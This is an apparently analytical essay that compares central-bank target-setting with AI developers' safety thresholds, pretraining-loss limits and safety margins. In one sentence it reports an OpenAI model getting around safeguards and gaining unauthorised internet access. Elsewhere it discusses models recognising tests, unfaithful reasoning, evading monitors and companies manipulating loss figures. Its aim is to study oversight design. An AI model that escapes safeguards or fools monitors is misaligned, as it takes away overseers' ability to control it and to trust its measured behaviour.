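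Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had experienced lower inflation since the 1950s, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This doesn't prove that independence was the cause, because countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent. The Federal Reserve was already legally independent in the 1970s, but it had no published inflation target and faced strong political pressure.

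### What AI developers have instead

No AI developer has an equivalent of central-bank independence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. The nearest counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report since April 2026. The Trust must approve the reviewers, but the policy doesn't give it the power to order a pause.

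The roadmap is a set of published targets, but Anthropic chooses them, can change them, and judges whether it has met them. By contrast, people judge the Federal Reserve by inflation figures that government statisticians calculate.

State laws add some accountability. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

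| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

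California also requires developers to follow the framework they publish. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law makes a company keep a promise only until the company withdraws it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its scaling policy remains voluntary. The Illinois audits could make it harder for a company to misreport what it is doing, though they won't start until 2028.

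### Unclear readings make promises easier to break

A published target works best when everyone can see whether an institution has met it. Anyone can compare the latest inflation figure with the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target. The Fed has no numerical target for maximum employment, so its officials had more room to interpret that goal in 2021.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and public proof that it had broken its promise would cost $15 billion in lost trust and business. If everyone can see that its model has crossed the threshold, pausing is cheaper. If critics have only a 50 per cent chance of proving it, continuing has an expected cost of $7.5 billion, so continuing is cheaper. The company can do this without lying by choosing the more convenient of two defensible readings.

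Anthropic can also change how it defines a threshold. It revised its AI research threshold in February, April and July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it made clear that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other causes were slowing progress by as much. It reasoned that progress might then continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. This may be sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

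In November, however, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it could have said otherwise given the evidence. By then, declaring it met no longer triggered a unilateral pause. This supports Karnofsky's claim that companies assess their models more honestly when the consequences are milder. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose the risk.

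### The delay of November 2026

Less than three weeks later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that companies had to slow down enough to build AI safely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

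Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its models got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

The delay shows that a company can slow down on its own without having promised to. But six weeks is far shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky thought the old policy would require. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it has given no public test for how much progress is enough. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors did not seem to think that a short delay would do much harm.

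Amodei also asked Congress to limit how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. Nolan reports that he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model for this. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. A federal law would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, and Anthropic could not rewrite it as it can its own policy.

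## Limits on a substitute measure: money growth in 1979 to 1982 and pretraining loss in 2026

A waiting period like the one Amodei suggested to Congress is easy to check, but models may improve a little or a lot in 60 days. People who can't measure a danger directly can instead limit something measurable that tends to rise with it. Central banks tried this with the quantity of money from the mid-1970s, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something similar for AI.

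### Why central banks counted money

In 1967 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a central bank could not steer by the natural rate of unemployment, because nobody knew what it was. He wanted the bank to announce a steady growth rate for the money stock and keep to it. His argument relies on a piece of arithmetic. A year's total spending on output equals the amount of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times the average dollar is spent on output that year. In growth rates, this is approximately:

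money growth + velocity growth = inflation + output growth

The equation is true by definition, but it helps a central bank control inflation only if velocity is predictable. In the United States, velocity was predictable for about three decades. The velocity of M1, which counts cash and checking accounts, rose by about 3 per cent a year. Output also grew by about 3 per cent a year, so over long periods inflation roughly equalled M1 growth.

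A central bank that wanted 2 per cent inflation could therefore aim for 2 per cent growth in M1, without estimating how many workers were idle. It still had to guess how fast output would grow. If its guess was a point too high, inflation would exceed the target by a point, but the error would not build up from year to year as errors in estimating the output gap had.

West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced its first money target for 1975, and Britain followed in 1976. The US Congress made the Federal Reserve report targets from 1975, but the Fed often missed them because it was reluctant to move interest rates far enough. Volcker's new procedure of October 1979 made much of that adjustment automatic. Banks had to hold reserves in proportion to their customers' deposits. The Fed estimated the reserves they would need if money grew on target, and supplied roughly that amount.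 If money grew faster, banks ran short of reserves and bid against each other for them, which pushed up the overnight interest rate without a vote by Fed policymakers.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had already seen such a relationship fail. In the late 1960s, economists had estimated how much money British people held at different incomes and interest rates. Their equations implied that if the Bank raised interest rates, people would move money from bank accounts into bonds. In 1971 the authorities removed their ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. But banks, now free to compete, paid more interest on deposits when rates rose, so customers had less reason to move their money. Over the next two years, broad money (cash and most bank deposits) grew by about a quarter a year, much faster than the equations predicted.

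Goodhart's law, as he stated it in a 1975 paper, is that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a later, broader version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original concerns a relationship between two things, here interest rates and money, that holds while nobody is using one to control the other.

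Britain provided a clearer example. From 1973 the Bank of England at times used a scheme known as the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks responded by arranging for customers to buy short-term debts that the banks guaranteed. These were almost as safe and convenient as deposits, but the official statistics did not count them as money. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, customers moved this money back into deposits, and the official measure of broad money jumped by about 5 per cent in July.

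The government had just announced a target of 7 to 11 per cent for the year, and money grew by close to 20 per cent. By that measure, policy was far too loose. But interest rates had recently been at a record 17 per cent, and the pound and unemployment were both rising fast. The government trusted those signs and cut interest rates in November. It had given up the target altogether by 1987.

### How the American target failed

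US law had long forbidden banks to pay interest on checking accounts. From January 1981, banks across the country could offer accounts that did, and people moved savings into them. This raised M1 even though people were not planning to spend more. The Federal Reserve estimated how much of the new money had come from savings and tried to subtract it. Adjusted M1 grew by 2.3 per cent in 1981, below the target range of 3.5 to 6 per cent.

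In 1982 M1 grew by about 8.5 per cent, against a target of 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. But total spending rose only slowly, and the economy was in a deep recession. Inflation and interest rates were falling, so people lost less by keeping money in checking accounts and kept more there. Velocity, which had long risen by about 3 per cent a year, fell by about 5 per cent.

By the equation above, a central bank that held M1 growth to 4 per cent and expected velocity to rise by 3 per cent would expect total spending to rise by 7 per cent. With velocity falling by 5 per cent, spending would shrink by 1 per cent. Velocity would have been somewhat different under a different policy, but keeping to the target would probably have made the recession considerably worse.

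The Federal Reserve set M1 aside in October 1982 and stopped announcing a target for it in 1987. It relied more on the broader M2 until the early 1990s, when savers moved money into mutual funds and M2 also stopped tracking spending. Canada had dropped its target in 1982. Gerald Bouey, the head of its central bank, said the bank did so because the money measures had stopped working.

Goodhart's law explains only part of this. British banks found ways around the corset because it cost them money. But in the United States, Congress had changed the rules on checking accounts for other reasons, and velocity fell partly because the policy was bringing inflation down.

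### Did the target help anyway?

US consumer price inflation fell from 14.8 per cent in early 1980 to below 4 per cent by the end of 1982, while the Federal Reserve was missing its money growth targets. Defenders of the targets say they made the fall in inflation politically possible. Few officials would have voted openly for an interest rate of 19 per cent. Under the new procedure they voted for a rate of money growth, which sounded moderate, and could say that the market had set the interest rate. The Fed also used the targets to signal to the public that it would no longer back down when rates became painful.

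The figures fit this defence better than they fit Friedman's theory. M1 grew at least as fast in 1982 as in 1979, so slower money growth can't explain why inflation fell so much. High interest rates caused most of the fall, and the targets helped officials keep rates high. Friedman complained that the Federal Reserve had never controlled money steadily. He warned in 1983 that the recent burst of money growth would soon bring inflation back, but inflation stayed at around 4 per cent for the next two years.

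The Bundesbank set money growth targets until the euro's launch in 1999 and missed about half of them. It used them mainly to explain its decisions, overrode them when following them would have been a mistake, and had one of the best inflation records in the rich world. A flawed target can therefore be useful to an institution that people already trust to interpret it. The Bundesbank could also look at inflation itself to see whether its policy was working.

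### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI developers to watch how well their models predict text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, then computes:

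loss = average of −ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0. If it gave each correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. The loss is also called log-perplexity. It has to be measured on text that is new to the model, which might otherwise have memorised it.

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to giving every correct token a 37 per cent chance. The equivalent chance is 40 per cent at 0.91 and 47 per cent at 0.76, the loss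 of one recent model.

These differences in loss look small because much of any text is easy to predict. Almost any model can predict the closing bracket in a line of code, for example. A slightly lower average loss may come from a large improvement on the few tokens that require the model to work out what the program is for. Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from pretraining, and that other techniques mainly put it to use. He says new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear once loss fell below 0.8.

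### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where the model in effect gives each correct token about a 50% chance. He doesn't know what these capabilities will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as loss falls, because models will recognise tests more often and their written reasoning will reflect what they are doing less reliably.

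Developers would therefore agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI staff quickly said this was not yet a specific proposal.

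Loss has several advantages as a basis for a limit. Benchmarks go out of date when models solve them, but loss still has room to fall. Measuring loss also doesn't require estimating how fast research would go without AI, which made Anthropic's threshold for research speed so hard to judge. And loss reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. That matters because, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

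A public number would also make a promise harder to reinterpret. A company would only have to admit that the number was below the limit, rather than declare its own model dangerous, which Karnofsky found Anthropic's staff were under pressure to avoid. Volcker's committee got similar help from its money target.

But no one knows where the limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's window is an extrapolation from a few models. It could be too high or too low, like an estimate of the natural rate of unemployment. Developers may find out which only by going past it.

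### Seven times faster since February

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published its reading of the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to the data, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the bend in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the recent pace, a developer with a model at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

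Companies negotiating a limit would want to know which pace to expect, but they can't learn this from the chart. The steep part covers only about nine months. All 13 models came from OpenAI, which tested them on a small amount of its own code. Loss may not fall equally on English prose or biology papers. Cotra and Denain discuss what further data would help explain the bend. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or only trained larger models.

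The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible. He also reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokens tend to be longer, which makes each one harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the early part of the curve look flatter than it was.

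Another explanation is that the measurements are right but may not show a lasting trend. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem around the time of the bend. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, with much more computing power than it could use before. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation, but does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. As with the output gap, only later data will settle this.

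### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, good for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. The table gives the losses OpenAI published and the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index.

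| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was progressing by about 1.5 points a month, and at that pace 22 points would take more than a year. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

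Kaplan concludes that a low loss gives a rough lower bound on what a model can do, but not the upper bound that a safety limit needs. The link between money and spending broke while central banks were relying on it, but the link between loss and ability was already weak before anyone proposed a limit. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, although the time horizon measured by METR was doubling every few months for much of that time.

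The second drawback is that developers can change the loss without changing the ability it is supposed to represent. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, mentions that the training setup and the format of the test can both affect the number. Loss also depends on how confident a model is, not just how often it is right. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a 45 per cent chance and a wrong token 55 per cent. Its first choice is never right, but its loss is 0.80. Another model gives the correct token 90 per cent four times out of five and 1 per cent the fifth time. Its first choice is usually right, but its loss is about 1.0, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Real models are much less lopsided, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always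 the more accurate one.

Finally, Kaplan thinks a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. This objection is the closest to Goodhart's law. Under the corset, banks moved business out of the category that officials counted, and a developer at a loss limit would have a similar reason to move effort out of pretraining. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better ways of training.

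### Comparing companies

A common limit would also require companies to measure loss in the same unit, but each now measures it on its own data. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared. Even on the same text, their figures would differ because Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does.

Suppose two models predict a short phrase equally well, each giving it a one-in-eight chance. Each model's total loss on the phrase is 2.08, the negative natural logarithm of one eighth. If the first model's system divides the phrase into two tokens, its average loss per token is 1.04, which is worse than GPT-3.5's. If the second model's system divides it into three, the average is 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's danger window. A limit on loss per token would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim points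 out.

Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens can fix this. OpenAI staff said such an adjustment would not be hard, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared set of test texts. The three write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

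Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. Companies usually want good scores, but a company near the limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing a Z zero probability, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but to catch subtler versions, they might have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out what the company had suppressed. Some cases have no clear answer, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once for good technical reasons.

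### Progress that piles up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better algorithms while a limit on loss stopped them from training better models. If these advances made training three times as efficient in a year, a company that had waited a year could train a model as though it had three times the computing power. It might recover much of the lost year in a single training run. A company that broke the agreement could do the same, and so could a thief or a rival who obtained the algorithms through a leak.

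If gw is right about OpenAI's two-year backlog, the company's own loss curve shows what could happen when a limit on pretraining loss ends. Nobody had imposed a limit on OpenAI, but research accumulated without a matching improvement in pretrained models, and then loss fell seven times as fast as before. With a limit, the people responsible for monitoring would face the most dangerous period of growth just after it ended.

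The paper also suggests that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one of them into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could then find a way to build stronger models without crossing the limit.

They still favour a limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. A delay gives people more time now, and it makes things worse overall only if the faster progress during the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments or companies might also keep the limit in place or raise it gradually, which would prevent a sudden catch-up. They expect that people would notice blatant cheating and could then improve the rules. A limit that ignores reinforcement learning is incomplete, but they think one real standard would make it easier to add others. They would be much more enthusiastic if the agreement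 also restricted research on better algorithms and named an independent judge, which Pachocki's post doesn't do.

Their case doesn't depend on knowing what happens at 0.70. They think AI development should slow down now because security and the control of AI systems are already inadequate, so a roughly right limit is good enough. Someone who would slow down only near a real danger can't dismiss the problem so easily, and also has to know when to lift the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that nobody can get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The Federal Reserve could drop its money target in 1982 because it could see that inflation had fallen. Pachocki's milestone for monitoring would need its own test.

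### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan supports sharing data on loss but wants a limit to rest on several measures. As Faisal describes the plan, one would be a score for the finished model, such as a capabilities index, so that it includes the effect of reinforcement learning. Another would test whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a third would estimate how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

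This would close the largest gap in Pachocki's measure, but developers have had trouble with all three replacements. An index may not rise in equal steps, models may recognise the tests, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed-up varied widely depending on the analysis. The measures closest to the danger also leave the most room for judgement, so a company could reinterpret them more easily than a loss figure.

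The limit's reliability would depend heavily on how the measures were combined. Suppose each of the three misses a real danger one time in five and gives a false alarm one time in ten, and that their errors are independent. If any one of them is enough to trigger the limit, the three together will miss fewer than one danger in a hundred but give a false alarm 27 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the limit fails to trigger in about half of the dangerous cases. The Federal Reserve's September 2020 guidance took the second approach, requiring every condition to hold before interest rates could rise. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Weak elicitation would lower a model's scores on both the capabilities index and the tests of evading monitors, so adding measures would help less than these figures suggest.

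## How large a safety margin delay and error require

Whatever a developer measures, it has to choose how far below the threshold to act, and a short formula gives the distance.

Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and L months pass between the day a model reaches the level that should prompt action and the day the safeguards take effect. The ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in that time. Suppose also that the true level may be up to k times the measured one. To stay below the threshold, the developer has to act when the reading reaches:

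threshold ÷ (2^(L/d) × k)

A model could reach the action level the day after a test, so a developer that tests every three months may lose three months before the next test. If analysing the results then takes one month and putting safeguards in place takes four, L is 8 months. Four months is a guess, and an optimistic one for safeguards built from scratch, since OpenAI worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was 16 hours, with an upper bound of 55, which gives a k of about 3.4 (55 divided by 16).

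| Doubling time | Growth in 8 months | Growth × error allowance | Months of warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.7 times | 16 times | 14.4 |
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 7.6 times | 20.5 |

On the faster trend, the developer should act at about one-sixteenth of the threshold. If the danger began at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the developer would have to act when the measured horizon reached 10 hours. The true horizon might then be 34 hours, and eight months of growth would raise it to about 160 hours.

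If the reading was right, the horizon would be only about 47 hours when the safeguards were ready and would take another 6.4 months to reach 160 hours, so the allowance for error alone would have made the developer act about six months early. On the slower trend, the same allowance makes the developer act a year early, because the ability takes longer to grow by a factor of 3.4. Faster growth therefore makes delay more dangerous but reduces how early the developer must act to allow for measurement error.

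The developer also has to decide how sure it wants to be. There is about a one in 40 chance that the true value is above the upper bound of METR's interval. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a developer willing to be wrong one time in six could use a k of 1.9 and act at about one-ninth of the threshold. But the interval only accounts for error from the choice of tasks, not from weak elicitation. If better tools could double the horizon, a developer using the upper bound would need a k of 6.9 and would have to act at one thirty-second of the threshold.

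In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the company's 2024 policy, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that the company's tests had involved "significant under-elicitation". The employee thought this didn't matter because the models were far enough below the thresholds. A wide margin protects a developer even when the developer doesn't know how large its errors are.

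If the developer halts training at the first worrying result, L falls to 4, the growth factor falls to 2.2, and the total margin falls to about 7. A company that won't pause therefore needs about twice the margin of one that will. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause without announcing a wider margin in its place.

### If growth speeds up or an ability appears suddenly

A gradual acceleration changes the result much less than a sudden one. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, growth over eight months is 6.3-fold instead of 4.7-fold. But if the pace doubles at the start of the delay, the doubling time d falls to 1.8 months and the growth factor is squared, to about 22. With the same allowance for error, the developer would have to act at one seventy-fifth of the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is meant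 to detect this kind of doubling in pace, so a company that reaches it should recalculate its margins for every other threshold.

The formula also assumes that the reading rises before the danger arrives. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes the project about 3 per cent of the time. That rises to 11 per cent at 80 per cent per step, and to 35 per cent at 90 per cent per step. A test that counts only finished projects would show almost no progress until late and then a sudden jump, even though the model had been improving steadily.

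Testers can get earlier notice of an ability by scoring each step of a task separately. But if an ability appears between one model and the next with no earlier sign in any test, no safety margin based on measured ability will help. The developer would then have to either make each new model a smaller advance on the last or add safeguards before it had any evidence of the ability.

### What Anthropic's buffers were worth in months

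Anthropic stated its margins in effective compute, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined as roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. If better methods let a company use 10 units of computing power to train a model that would once have needed 40, the model's effective compute is 40. Anthropic planned to work out the figure from the model's performance, such as its loss on test text. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a fourfold increase means that the model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the old model would have if trained with four times the computing power.

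The 2024 policy also estimated how fast the leading models had improved between 2018 and 2024. Each year, computing power grew by a factor of 4.2, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after pretraining contributed roughly another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give about a 35-fold increase a year. At that pace, the fourfold increase between tests takes 4.7 months, and the 2023 policy's sixfold buffer covers about six months of progress.

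The 2023 policy also required a test every three months, during which effective compute would grow 2.4 times. Adding a month for analysis brings the growth to 3.3 times, which leaves a factor of 1.8 of the buffer for error, or about two months of progress. The example above allowed more than six months for error. The buffer left no time for building safeguards and needed none, because training had to pause until they were ready. Without the pause, effective compute would grow nearly 11 times in eight months, which would exceed the buffer even with no allowance for error.

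Anthropic's 2024 policy set a longer interval between full assessments. One was due after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation, whichever came first. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. At the average pace, models would improve over those seven months as much as they would from an eightfold increase in computing power.

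In the same revision the company dropped the sixfold buffer, which it had struggled to put into practice. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to informally forecast its results in the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. It was honest to drop a number that nobody could justify. But any testing schedule allows some growth between decisions, and outsiders could no longer compare that growth with a stated margin.

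### Brainard's case for doing less

Under the margin formula, a developer that is less sure of its readings should act earlier. Brainard's principle seems to imply the opposite, since it advises caution in acting, like starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose effect is uncertain. Brainard (1967) derived the principle in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* for a policymaker unsure how strongly its own tool works.

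Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points. Raising the interest rate by 1 point lowers inflation by either 0.25 or 0.75 points, with equal probability, so the average effect is 0.5. The bank measures harm as the square of the gap between the actual fall in inflation and the 2-point target. If it assumes the average effect, it raises the rate by 4 points. Inflation then falls by either 1 point or 3. Both results miss the target by 1 point, so the harm is 1 either way.

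A larger rate rise also makes the result more uncertain, so the bank can do better with a smaller one. The best response is:

rate rise = desired fall × average effect ÷ (average effect² + variance of the effect)

The variance here is 0.0625, so the formula gives 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3125, or 3.2 points. Inflation then falls by either 0.8 or 2.4 points, and the average harm is 0.8 instead of 1.

This applies to uncertainty about the tool. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* explains the usual result that, if the bank is unsure only about what will happen to the economy, it should act on its best estimate as though it were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

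In 1995 Alan Blinder, then a central banker, said Brainard's advice was to work out the right response as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Blinder thought this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes one way the advice can fail. If people expect a weak response to inflation, prices rise further, and the central bank ends up raising rates just as much with inflation further from its target. If people are slow to understand the shock, the bank can safely respond cautiously, but only at first. The paper also cites Söderström, who found that a central bank should respond more strongly when it doesn't know how long inflation will last.

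Brainard's assumptions fit AI safeguards poorly because his squared measure counts doing too much and doing too little as equally harmful. Suppose that in the example above, falling short of the target does four times as much harm as overshooting it by the same distance. The best rate rise is then about 4.3 points, more than the bank would choose if it were certain of the effect. This asymmetry is why Powell made an exception to the principle for severe events, and that exception covers most capability thresholds. It also justifies including k in the margin formula, where certainty equivalence would omit it.

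However, Brainard's advice to use less of whatever has an uncertain effect also fits decisions about the size of training runs, because nobody can say precisely how much dangerous ability a larger run will add. On that reading, the advice favours smaller increases in scale between tests, as Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for models just below a threshold.

### Reacting to changes instead of levels

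The errors of the 1970s came from estimates of a level, the natural rate of unemployment. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, studied a rule that doesn't use it:

new interest rate = old interest rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × (change in unemployment)

If inflation is 1 point above target and unemployment has fallen by 0.1 points since the last quarter, the bank raises its rate by 0.35 + 0.6, or about 0.95 points. It doesn't need to know whether unemployment is above or below the natural rate, and because it starts from the current interest rate, it doesn't need to know the neutral one either.

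They compared this with versions of Taylor's formula in a model of the US economy. The table gives their measure of harm, which combines swings in inflation, unemployment and interest rates, so lower is better. "Typical" errors are those they thought most likely.

| Rule | No errors | Typical errors | Errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's formula, tuned for no errors | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 |
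| Taylor's formula, tuned for typical errors | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 |
| Rule based on changes | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

A central bank that prepares for errors that never occur does slightly worse than one that rightly expects none, scoring 2.02 instead of 1.54, where lower is better. But a bank that wrongly expects no errors does more than four times as badly as one that prepared for them. A policymaker who thinks the errors could be anywhere from zero to twice the typical size should therefore act as if they will be closer to twice the typical size than to the average. This supports choosing a k near the top of the range, if acting too late is also the more harmful mistake in AI.

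The rule does well partly because it changes interest rates in small, lasting steps, and people in the model adjust their spending and prices to the rates they expect. *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2005) found that rules based on changes also worked well when the public and the central bank were still learning how the economy behaves.

A developer could strengthen its safeguards each time an ability doubles, without deciding where the threshold is. Even if its tests always brought out only half of what a model can do, they would still measure the doubling correctly. Under its policies, Anthropic already used changes in its models to decide when to test, but not to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

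But the central bank's rule also includes inflation. If interest rates have been too low for years, inflation rises, and the rule keeps raising rates until inflation falls. A developer has no equivalent for a catastrophic danger because it can't use a series of small catastrophes to correct its course, so its safeguards could grow in step with ability and still be too weak at every stage. Elicitation also improves unevenly, so testing errors don't always cancel out.

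### Thresholds that nobody can locate

The margin formula assumes the threshold is known, but nobody knows what time horizon or pretraining loss would be dangerous. Climate economists have studied a similar problem, in which warming past an unknown temperature permanently changes the climate.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assume that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C above the level of 1900. The policymaker notices at once when the world crosses it, so every temperature already reached without a change is known to be safe. The chance of crossing it in the next step is:

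size of the step ÷ (4.27 − current warming)

Going from 1 to 1.1 degrees carries a risk of 0.1 ÷ 3.27, or about 3 per cent, while going from 3 to 3.1 degrees carries a risk of about 8 per cent. Contrary to what many people would expect, a long record of safe steps makes the next step riskier, because fewer places are left where the threshold could be.

The best policy in Lemoine and Traeger's model is to slow down rather than stop. It raises the carbon tax by up to 45 per cent in the near term and lowers peak warming from about 3.3°C by up to half a degree. *Watch Your Step* (2014), the published version, adds that the threshold raises the best tax by more over time.

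As in Lemoine and Traeger's model, an AI developer doesn't know where the threshold is. Crossing it may also be irreversible if someone steals a model's weights. But a developer often wouldn't notice the crossing at once. Anthropic's 2024 policy defined its weapons threshold by what attackers could achieve with up to a year to work. An AI model could therefore have passed the threshold months ago without anyone yet having been harmed, so the lack of disasters from earlier models is weaker evidence of safety than it would be in Lemoine and Traeger's model.

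### When the harm arrives late

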